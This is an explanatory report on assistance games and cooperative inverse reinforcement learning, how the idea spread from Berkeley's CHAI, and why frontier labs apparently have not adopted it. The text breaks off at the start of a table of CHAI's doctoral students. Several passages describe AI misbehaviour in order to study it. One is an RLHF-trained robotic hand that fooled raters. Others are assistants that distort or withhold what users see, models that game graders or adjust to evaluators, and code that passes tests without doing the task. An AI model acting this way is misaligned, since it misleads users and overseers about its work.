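# Assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: academic spread and neglect by frontier AI labs

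## Background: the idea, the research centre and the question

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards one goal, which only the person knows at the outset. The machine scores well only if things go well by the person's standard, which it has to work out from what the person does. Four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley published the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They offered it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine's actions to serve the values of the people around it. The model was first called CIRL, after the paper's title.

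The idea spread widely in academic AI safety through a research centre, its doctoral students, a popular book and many citations. But none of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, has said publicly that it trains its main models by solving an assistance game. The method most closely associated with their chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) described RLHF and its variants as part of the dominant way to train AI assistants and asked why assistance games "remain a poorly studied method" for the same job. Two of the idea's four inventors were among the co-authors, so this is its proponents' own account of its status nine years after it was introduced.

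Citations, graduates and a popular book all spread an idea, but it is much less clear which of them, if any, changes how companies build AI systems. Assistance games are a good test case because they spread so widely in academia yet have seen so little visible use in industry.

### Rewards and wrongly stated goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the program receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and the policy is the program's rule for picking actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of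 moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in AI.

Stuart Russell, one of the four Berkeley authors, explained the idea in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) using Google DeepMind's DQN, a program that plays video games. DQN received the Atari screen and the score, was told nothing about aliens or bullets, and aimed only to increase its score.

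In a video game the goal is to score points, but elsewhere a person has to write the reward function, and people write bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. Suppose a room holds ten patches of dirt, each worth one point. A robot that cleans the room and stops earns ten points. A robot that dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up again can earn another ten each time, so the best policy under this reward function is to keep dumping and cleaning for ever. The robot is correctly following its reward function, but the designer rewarded the act of cleaning when the goal was a clean floor.

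The worry is much older than the field. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone using a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." In a 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers had treated choosing the goal as someone else's job. They worked on better ways of maximising whatever function they were given, and blamed the function if the results were bad. He thought this would become more dangerous as the maximising improved, since a capable system with a slightly wrong goal can do far more damage than a weak one.

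### Learning the goal by watching

If people cannot write down what they want, a machine may be able to infer it from how they behave. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Russell's example was a household robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and then look happy. The robot should conclude that this person values coffee in the morning.

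The inference needs an assumption, now usually called a human model, about how people with given goals choose their actions. Early IRL work assumed that people act optimally. Later versions assumed that people are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Even with a human model, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who walks past the coffee machine may dislike coffee, or may have had two cups already.

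Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in IRL as a solution to value alignment. The first is that a robot that simply adopts the reward function it has inferred from someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's objective the person's reward and letting it learn what that reward is. The second, deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what a button does. CIRL allows for this behaviour by treating the person and the robot as two players with one shared reward.

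From the machine's side, such a game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each thing the hidden part might be, and revises that belief as evidence comes in. Suppose a robot initially assigns equal probability to its owner wanting tea and wanting coffee. It assumes that an owner who wants tea reaches for the kettle first 80% of the time, and that one who wants coffee does so 40% of the time. If the owner reaches for the kettle first, the probability of tea rises from one half to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds.

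The robot may as well start making the tea if a wrong drink would matter little, but it should ask first if a wrong drink would matter a lot and a question would be almost no bother. It can choose to ask because in a POMDP an action can be worth taking purely for the information it brings. Much of the appeal of assistance games is that nobody has to write "ask when unsure" into the machine as a separate rule. The drawback is the computation required, since planning has to account for every belief the robot might come to hold as well as every state of the world.

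### Berkeley in 2016

Russell was a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student advised by Russell and his colleagues Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. The same year, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, with Abbeel and Dragan among his co-investigators and a founding grant from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (2016).

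The form of the idea owes much to the AI of the time. The most impressive systems played games. DQN had learned to play Atari games, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. These programs were very good at raising a score but had no model of what people wanted. Russell told Quanta Magazine that DQN failed at games that required thinking many steps ahead, such as fetching a key before opening a door. No language model could yet give a useful answer about human preferences; OpenAI's GPT-2, an early sign of what such models might do, came out only in February 2019. A researcher in 2016 would therefore naturally picture advanced AI as a powerful maximiser that still had to be given a goal.

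Russell hoped that machines could learn human values from the record of human behaviour. He said that books, films and the web are full of information about what people do and what other people think of it: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why." CHAI's list of possible research topics included value alignment through IRL from text and video. In its crudest form, the plan was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour and then train a system to maximise it. Researchers knew at the time that this was naive. Russell wrote in Edge that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and that nobody yet knew whether better decision-making would magnify small errors in the values a machine had learned.

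The same essay describes something close to an assistance game, a year before assistance games were introduced. Russell argued that a machine that starts with very broad beliefs about what people might value, and is averse to risk, should have a long conversation with them before doing anything serious. No program in 2015 could have held such a conversation. The later programs that could had learned much of what he hoped machines would find in books and on the web, but they learned it by predicting text, without IRL. The labs' problem then became getting a model that could already talk about human preferences to act on them.

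### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF was the labs' main answer. It is part of what they call post-training, everything done to a language model after it has learned to predict text. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), whose many authors include Dragan and Hadfield-Menell, divides RLHF into three steps.

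1. Collect feedback. The model produces, say, two versions of a conversation, and a person marks the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second network that gives each output a score, and training adjusts it until the scores match the human choices. In the usual version the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time.
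3. Optimise the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Casper and colleagues trace RLHF back to revealed preference theory, the economists' idea that choices show what people want. IRL rests on the same idea. Both are forms of reward learning, which first estimates a reward function and then optimises it as a separate step. In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning about the goal while it acts, and the person is a player in the game rather than an outside rater, as in RLHF.

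In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what the person actually wants, whereas in RLHF it depends on a prediction of what a rater will approve. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight, where it looked as if it was reaching the object.

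### Four grades of adoption

RLHF and assistance games grew out of some of the same earlier work, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the labs adopted assistance games. This report distinguishes four degrees of adoption.

| Grade | What would count |
|---|---|
| Training by solving an assistance game | The model faces a user whose goal it cannot see, and its reward depends on that goal over the whole interaction |
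| Using part of the formalism | One component, such as an explicit belief about goals or a simulated user with a hidden goal, inside some other training method |
| Seeking the same behaviour by another method | A model that asks before acting, or accepts correction, because raters, examples or written rules favoured it |
| Employing people trained in it | Staff who studied or published on assistance games, whatever they work on now |

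Adoption in the strict sense means the idea has been used in the training or design of a deployed model. Neither hiring nor citation alone meets that standard. The table includes employment because it is the easiest evidence to find and to overinterpret.

Deciding which grade applies requires knowing how the lab trained the model, because different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that receives a vague request may ask which file the user means because its training rewarded finding out the user's goal, or because raters happened to like the question.

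The table also does a poor job of capturing influence on how a lab thinks about alignment. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell said on Daniel Filan's podcast that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, a way to state an alignment problem exactly and study how it can go wrong. He did not claim that building current systems as solutions to such games would by itself do much about existential risk, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough. On that view, a lab could benefit from using the idea to analyse problems without changing its training code. That is a fair point about the inventors' aims, but it makes the claim of influence very hard to check.

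Checking is hard because the labs publish little about how they train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since several indicators were made stricter and only nine stayed the same. On the 34 indicators that cover data, computing power and training methods, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three points at most. Only about half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and what each stage optimises.

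The labs' own documents from 2026 give no more detail. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 has one sentence on post-training, which says the aim was an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution. A separate note mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", which sounds like the first step of RLHF. In the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two short paragraphs say that the company filters its data and that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Neither section says what the reward was or whether anything played the part of a user, so neither rules out training against simulated users with hidden goals.

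The absence of assistance games from public documents is therefore weak evidence that labs do not use them. It is probably weakest for the second grade, since a lab can borrow one component without outsiders noticing. A wholesale change of training method would be harder to keep out of research papers and conference discussions. The 2025 remark by Laidlaw and colleagues is somewhat stronger evidence, because they had the most reason to notice if a lab had taken up their method, but they too were judging from outside.

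## How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game between the human and the robot by eight elements. The table lists these elements and their values in their example, in which a robot helps someone make office supplies.

| Element | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | Everything about the situation that both players can see | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
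| Human actions, A^H | What the human can do | Make two paperclips, two staples or one of each |
| Robot actions, A^R | What the robot can do | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| Transitions, T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Reward parameters, θ | What the human wants, which only the human sees | A number from 0 to 1, the value of a paperclip |
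| Shared reward, R | The points both players receive, which depend on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each new paperclip and 1 − θ for each new staple |
| Prior, P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | Every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely |
| Discount, γ | The weight on later rewards | 1, so both rounds count in full |

The reward parameters θ can be anything that specifies the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

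The definition assumes that θ never changes and that the human knows it from the start. Real people often find out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models this case as a row of slot machines whose payouts nobody knows at first. The human suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the human learns from the result. In simulations, a robot with a correct model of how the human was learning improved the results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. A robot that assumed the human already knew the best machine and chose it except for occasional mistakes could do worse than the human playing alone.

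Researchers still use the basic model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the same two players interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

### One round of play

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state.

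The robot earns the reward but cannot see it. Its policy can use only the states and actions it has observed. If it could see the reward after every round, it could infer θ from the rewards and would have much less need to study the human.

It learns from the human's actions instead, by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) × π(a | s, θ) / Z

Here b(θ) is the robot's belief before the round and b′(θ) its belief afterwards. The human model, π(a | s, θ), is the probability that a human with reward parameters θ would take action a in state s. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

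Suppose the robot in the office-supplies game expects the human to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each item if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is higher. When the human makes two staples, the robot rules out every θ above 1/3. The values below 1/3 remain equally likely, with an average of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with nothing more to learn should act as though θ were equal to its average, so this robot acts as though a paperclip were worth 1/6.

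The robot would have drawn a different conclusion from the same action if it had used a different model of the human. If it assumes that the human makes two staples whenever staples are worth more than paperclips, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below 1/2, and its average estimate of θ is 1/4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an optimal policy pair, the two policies that the players would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the human saw θ. They proved that there is always an optimal pair that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot can forget the rest of the history. This makes the game far easier to solve than most two-player problems with private information, though it is still hard. An optimal pair is an ideal, however, because it treats both players as programmable, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in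 reality."

Parts of the model predate CIRL. In 2014, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, in which an assistant also infers a person's hidden goal from their actions and helps them achieve it. But they modelled the person as part of the environment, following a fixed rule regardless of how the assistant interprets their behaviour. In CIRL, the person is a player who shares the robot's score and so has a reason to teach it.

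Much later work has gone back to a fixed model of the human because it is easier. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, trained their assistants against a human model that did not adapt to them. Fixing the human model turns the game into a one-player POMDP, much as in the 2014 model.

### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game shows why it matters that the human has a reason to teach. The human makes two items, the robot sees which two and makes its own batch, and the game ends. The human's batch is tiny compared with the robot's, so its main value is in showing the robot what the human wants.

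Let m be the robot's average estimate of θ after it sees the human's choice. The robot expects 90m points from making 90 paperclips, 90(1 − m) from making 90 staples, and 50 from making 50 of each. Making 50 of each is therefore best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9. Otherwise, the robot should make 90 of whichever item seems more valuable.

A human who simply acts on preference values two paperclips at 2θ, two staples at 2(1 − θ) and one of each at 1. This human makes two paperclips when θ is above 1/2 and two staples when it is below. At exactly 1/2, all three choices are equally good, and the human is assumed to make one of each.

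A robot that knows this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 1/2 and 1. The average is 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips. Together, the two players score 2θ + 90θ, or 92θ. That is an excellent result if θ is 0.9. If θ is barely above 1/2, the person likes staples almost as much as paperclips, and the total is only about 46.

If this human had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that the two items were about equally valuable and made 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51 points. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the first-round score by 0.02 points but raises the value of the robot's batch from 45.9 to 50.

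Teaching is better for the human as long as its value, 51, is more than she could get by acting on preference. When θ is above 1/2, acting on preference is worth 92θ, so θ must be below 51/92, or about 0.55. By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92, or about 0.45. A teaching human makes one of each whenever θ lies between these limits. The robot's best response to one of each is still the mixed batch, so neither player could gain by changing policy alone.

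Averaged over all values of θ, though, teaching raises the total only from 69 to 69.27, and a robot that knew θ exactly would raise it only to 69.28. Most of the benefit comes from watching the human at all. A robot with no information would make 50 of each, for an output worth 50, while one that watches a human act on preference produces output worth 67.5 on average.

Plain IRL is the robot's best response to a human who demonstrates the task as an expert would if working alone. The example proves that, in some games, such a demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that runs IRL. A sensible human would then depart from the behaviour that IRL assumes, even though the human and the robot want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly. How much a robot loses by ignoring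 teaching depends on the game, and in this example the loss is tiny on average.

### Pedagogic and pragmatic behaviour

Researchers now call a human's behavior pedagogic when the human chooses actions to teach the robot, and they call a robot pragmatic when it interprets the actions as chosen for that purpose. The terms come from the study of teaching and conversation. In conversation, listeners routinely consider why a speaker said one thing instead of another.

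Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested pedagogic behaviour in a larger simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. The robot used IRL to estimate the value of each area, then had to navigate on its own from a random position. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A pedagogic demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters, the robot lost less reward after the pedagogic demonstrations than after the expert ones, whether the reward depended on three features of the grid or ten.

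The robot did best when it assumed that the human was fairly good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the human. Expecting perfection also limits what it can learn, because many different goals can have the same perfect path and the human has no way to signal which one is right.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes the same problem in a simple building task. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked. An L shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. If the human wants the other possible shape, the next block has to go at the side.

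Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the human wants the L, but the human wants the other shape and places a block at the side. An expert working alone would always place it there when building the other shape, and half the time when building the L. The probability of the other shape therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is one third. The robot still thinks the L is more likely, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong structure. The human could not have prevented this, because the only other move, placing a block on top, would have made the robot surer of the L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed that this happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the other shape is below one third, however skilled it takes the human to be.

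They escape the trap by having the robot reason about a human who reasons about the robot:

1. Start with an expert who acts as if alone.
2. Work out what a naive robot would infer from that expert's actions, and how it would respond.
3. Work out what a pedagogic human would do, knowing how the naive robot responds.
4. Have the real robot interpret what it sees as the actions of that pedagogic human.

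A pedagogic human who wanted the L would place the block on top, because that makes the goal clear even to a naive robot. A pragmatic robot therefore infers that a block placed at the side means the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single pass reaches an optimal policy pair for a certain class of games. The class is narrow because one human action must be enough to identify the goal.

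Reading so much into one action is risky. If a human doing the same task ignores the robot, wants the L 80% of the time, and puts the side block down first in half of those cases, a pragmatic robot would misread those cases and build the wrong shape 40% of the time. The naive robot, which always builds the L, would be wrong only 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers had similar doubts about pragmatic robots. They reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, which gives the human more control over the result. This is a good reply when people know how the robot will interpret them, but it is weaker for first-time users.

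In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell found the same weakness in the slot-machine setting. If a human and a robot agree on a code in which the human's choices serve purely as messages, they can learn as fast as possible. But if the robot decodes the messages differently from how the human encodes them, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

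Players can also develop their own way to communicate. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), neural networks learned to play both parts in a game about collecting objects, without being instructed to ask or answer questions. In one experiment, the assistant learned to ask a question by moving into the other player's field of view. The other player moved until it could see the object, then stepped towards it only if the assistant should collect it. This supports the claim that communication can emerge from a shared reward. However, most training runs in that experiment became unstable and performance collapsed. The two networks had also learned their signals together, so a new partner might not have understood them.

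### Comparison with RLHF

RLHF differs from an assistance game in who acts, what earns the reward, what the machine remains unsure of and how long the interaction lasts. The two are easy to confuse because both involve people, models and a reward that has to be learned.

| | RLHF in its usual form | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The model produces outputs, and a rater outside the task compares them | The human and the machine both act in the same situation |
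| What earns reward | A high score from a model that predicts raters' choices | A good result by the human's own standard, θ |
| What stays uncertain | Nothing about the goal that the policy has to keep track of, since each output gets one score | θ, which the machine goes on learning about as it acts |
| How long it lasts | Often a single response | The whole interaction, including what the human does next |

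The difference shows when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to delete the old logs, and the user might mean either of two folders. Deleting the right folder scores 10 points, deleting the wrong one scores nothing, and asking a question subtracts 1 point for trying the user's patience. If the two folders are equally likely, guessing scores 5 points on average and asking scores 9. If the assistant is 95% sure, guessing scores 9.5 on average, so it is better than asking. An assistant that solves this game asks whenever it is less than 90% sure.

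In RLHF, raters may compare a question with a finished task, and the model learns to produce whichever they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training for highly rated single responses discourages assistants from asking questions or hedging their answers. This part of the contrast with assistance games comes from common practice, since RLHF also allows raters to judge whole conversations. Training on those ratings would give the model some reward for asking questions, because they would lead to a better result.

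The source of the reward is a deeper difference, but not a sharp one. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as one possible algorithm for solving an assistance game. In this view, the rater is the human player, whose only action is to pick the better of two attempts, so the human can communicate very little. RLHF also treats each choice as honest evidence about θ, even when the rater could not see what had happened.

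### Learning and acting as one problem

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues including Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, makes the fullest case for keeping learning and acting together. It compares assistance with reward learning, in which separate parts of the system learn and act. Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

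His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot cannot reach her to ask. All three pies have the same crust, so the sensible plan is to make the crust, ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A reward learner cannot form this plan, because the part that chooses actions cannot plan around what it will learn later. It has to guess the filling now or leave the whole job until Alice gets back.

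Separating learning from planning also leads to pointless questions. A household robot whose first task is to learn all of its owner's preferences would reasonably ask what time to serve dinner. It might also ask what colour to paint the house and where the owner would like to hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because the answers are all part of θ. A robot that learns and plans together can work out that the answer about aliens is very unlikely to affect its actions, so it can leave the question until it becomes relevant.

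Learning while acting also lets a robot help partway through a task. When someone starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can learn from those first few minutes and get out the mixing bowl. A reward learner could help only with the next pie, after watching the person bake a whole one.

Shah and colleagues also proved that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all the communication happens before any of the action. The office-supplies game has this form. Once the human has made two items, the robot will learn nothing more, so it loses nothing by acting on its average estimate of θ. Separating learning from acting is a disadvantage only when useful information could still arrive, which is normal for an assistant in a long conversation but rare for a program that answers a single question and stops.

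An optimal assistant can never do worse than an optimal reward learner, since it could always choose to do all its learning first. But this comparison assumes perfect solutions. Shah said on TalkRL that the paper works out what optimal agents would do and doesn't address how to build them. A rough solution to the full assistance game could easily be worse than a good solution to the simpler reward-learning problem.

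He also distinguished how a system acts from how its developers train it. In his view, training on human feedback could produce either a full assistant, which asks questions at the right moment and adjusts its plans to the answers, or a system that settles on a goal and pursues it. On this view, the 2020 paper is about how a finished system should behave, so it gives labs a reason to want models that keep learning about the user during a task, but no particular reason to stop using RLHF to get them.

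### The incentive to deceive

RLHF can reward a model for misleading its raters, as it rewarded the simulated hand that only seemed to reach for an object. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes this incentive, because an assistant that fools the user into thinking a failed job succeeded still gets a low score for the failure.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the point with an assistant that installs software on a remote computer for someone who wants to run an experiment. The installation works half the time, and the computer displays error messages only if the assistant turns them on. Running the experiment earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 points if it failed. Without the messages, running it would earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it and both players get nothing. With the messages on, the human runs the experiment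 only after a successful installation and the average is 0.5, so the best assistant turns them on. Earlier work on RLHF had found the opposite incentive, to hide errors to get a better rating.

That example is favourable because the assistant knows nothing that the human could not also see. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with exactly the human's goals may still do best by interfering with what the human sees. They found three reasons for this.

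One reason an assistant might interfere with what the human sees is that it may know something it cannot say. Suppose the human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which of them will work with the rest of the system. If it cannot send a message, its best move is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. The human then has less information about what is available but makes a better choice. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can explain, although Emmons and colleagues point out that explanations take time and that people may misunderstand them.

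An assistant may also have reason to distort what the human sees in order to find out what the human wants. In one example, a person chooses between two computers with the same kind of processor, and the assistant wants to know whether the person would prefer a different kind. It can make one computer appear to have the other kind of processor and see which one the person picks. This is close to what most people would call deception. It can be the best policy when the human just picks the better-looking option without trying to tell the assistant anything. If both players can communicate freely and the human plays well, the assistant doesn't need to do this.

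The assistant may also hide details because people make mistakes. In one example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth nothing, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page shows which setting is right and what it is worth, while a short summary shows only which is right. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error, in which people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. A user who has read the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the right setting is worth 1, and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86 points. A user who has read only the summary treats the right setting as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, so they choose correctly 98% of the time and average 3.93 points. An assistant that maximizes only the user's average score therefore shows the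 summary.

Few people would object to a short summary, but the example depends on the assistant having the right model of human error. An assistant that underestimated its user would withhold information the user could have used well, while acting in what it took to be the user's interest. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, if less certain, beliefs about the world. Users of real assistants rarely know the policy well enough to do this.

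The game removes the incentive to look good to a rater. It does not guarantee openness, which also depends on easy communication, a human who plays well and an accurate model of that human.

The original worry about raters has become more pressing. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and did much to develop RLHF. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a related remark, that models already adjust their behaviour to what they predict an evaluator is looking for. Christiano thinks fixing such tricks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary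 of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

Christiano's diagnosis makes assistance games attractive, but the game avoids the problem by assumption, defining the machine's reward as the human's true reward. Training needs an actual number for that reward. In a simulation, the designer can pick θ, hide it from the assistant and calculate the score. With a real user, nobody can look up θ, so the developer has to ask the user how things went or have someone else judge. The assistant can then once again earn reward by fooling the grader.

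A similar problem arises in simulation, because the score is only as good as the designer's description of the goal. If θ is a list of tests that a program should pass, an assistant can get a perfect score with code that passes those tests but does nothing else the user wanted.

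## How the idea spread through Berkeley and its graduates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released the CIRL paper in June 2016. Ten years later, most of the recent papers that develop the model still come from Berkeley or its graduates. Russell's book and lectures brought the general idea to a very large audience, but only a small group of researchers has extended or solved assistance games.

### The centre and its funding

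CHAI announced its opening on 29 August 2016, in *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave it a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years, without which the centre would probably not have opened when it did. Russell had about $2.1 million from other funders, but $1.5 million of that was spread over ten years, and he had already committed most of the total or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

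The funder wanted to build the field of AI safety. It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to draw in more researchers and establish the subject as part of mainstream AI. It also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. Neither condition required anyone to build a system based on CHAI's ideas.

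Good Ventures (2019), in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, records a later grant of $200,000 for research by students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy also recommended $705,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that works with CHAI, partly to pay machine learning researchers. The largest grant was a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures (2021), in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to January 2021. The three grants made directly to Berkeley total about $17.7 million. The renewal was worth roughly $2.4 million a year, compared with $1.1 million for the founding grant.

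Only part of this money can have gone into assistance games. *Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) lists them as one of five themes in CHAI's work that year. The others were recommender systems, defences against attacks on AI systems, cooperation among several agents, and AI's effects on society. CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers in those twelve months. None of the publications listed in the report has "assistance game" in its title, though a paper can use the model without naming it there. By then CHAI was a general AI safety centre, so its budget is a poor guide to how much work went into the model.

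### A book, a textbook and a workshop

CHAI put a lot of effort into publicity because, as Russell (2020) wrote in *Progress Report*, "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored." It also sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics. It wanted the whole field to adopt its approach and worried that the idea would stay within a small AI safety community.

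That approach was broader than the assistance game. CHAI used the name "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that it treats as fully known. Its proposed replacement had three principles:

1. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer.
2. The machine is uncertain what they prefer.
3. People's behaviour is evidence of what they prefer.

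An assistance game is one way to express these principles mathematically. Someone can accept all three without specifying a prior, a model of the human or reward parameters.

*Human Compatible*, Russell's book for general readers, came out in October 2019 and explained the principles without technical detail. He wanted it to raise public awareness and start converting AI researchers to a new way of thinking. It did well with the public. The *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Forbes* gave it "best book" awards, and publishers in five countries brought out translations. In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's best-known lecture series. Russell (2022), in *Progress Report*, put their audience in the tens of millions.

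The evidence that the book converted researchers is weaker. CHAI quoted praise from three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. One, Judea Pearl, called himself "a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling intelligent machines. Another, Andrew Yao, wrote that Russell's solution had "opened up a new research direction in AI." Yao's remark is closer to what CHAI wanted, because a researcher can share Russell's concerns and still work on a different solution. But both remarks are endorsements of a book, and they are little evidence of what either man's colleagues or students then worked on.

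Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, introduced students to the mathematics. CHAI reported in 2020 that almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it. The fourth edition, published that year, covers the three principles and most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. The book has probably given the formal model its widest exposure, but it has more than 1,100 pages, and a lecturer who assigns it may never reach that material.

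Teaching at Berkeley reached far fewer people, but in much more depth. Russell and Dragan ran a graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, before CHAI opened. By 2020 the centre had about 25 doctoral students. It also took interns, whom the graduate students helped choose and supervise.

CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020 and over 200 in 2023. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of it. However, CHAI had invited people on the recommendation of earlier participants, and it did not report what the changes were. The 2023 workshop's eight subjects included the alignment of large language models, AI governance and human value learning. Assistance games were not a separate subject, though they would have fitted under human value learning.

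### Where the students went

All this teaching had its strongest effect on people's careers. The table lists seven doctoral students who worked on assistance games or close extensions of them. Most of its information comes from CHAI's *Our People*, which is out of date in places. In September 2026 it still listed Hadfield-Menell as about to start at MIT in July 2021, so some of the others may also have moved on.

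| Doctoral student | Work on the model | Where they went | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
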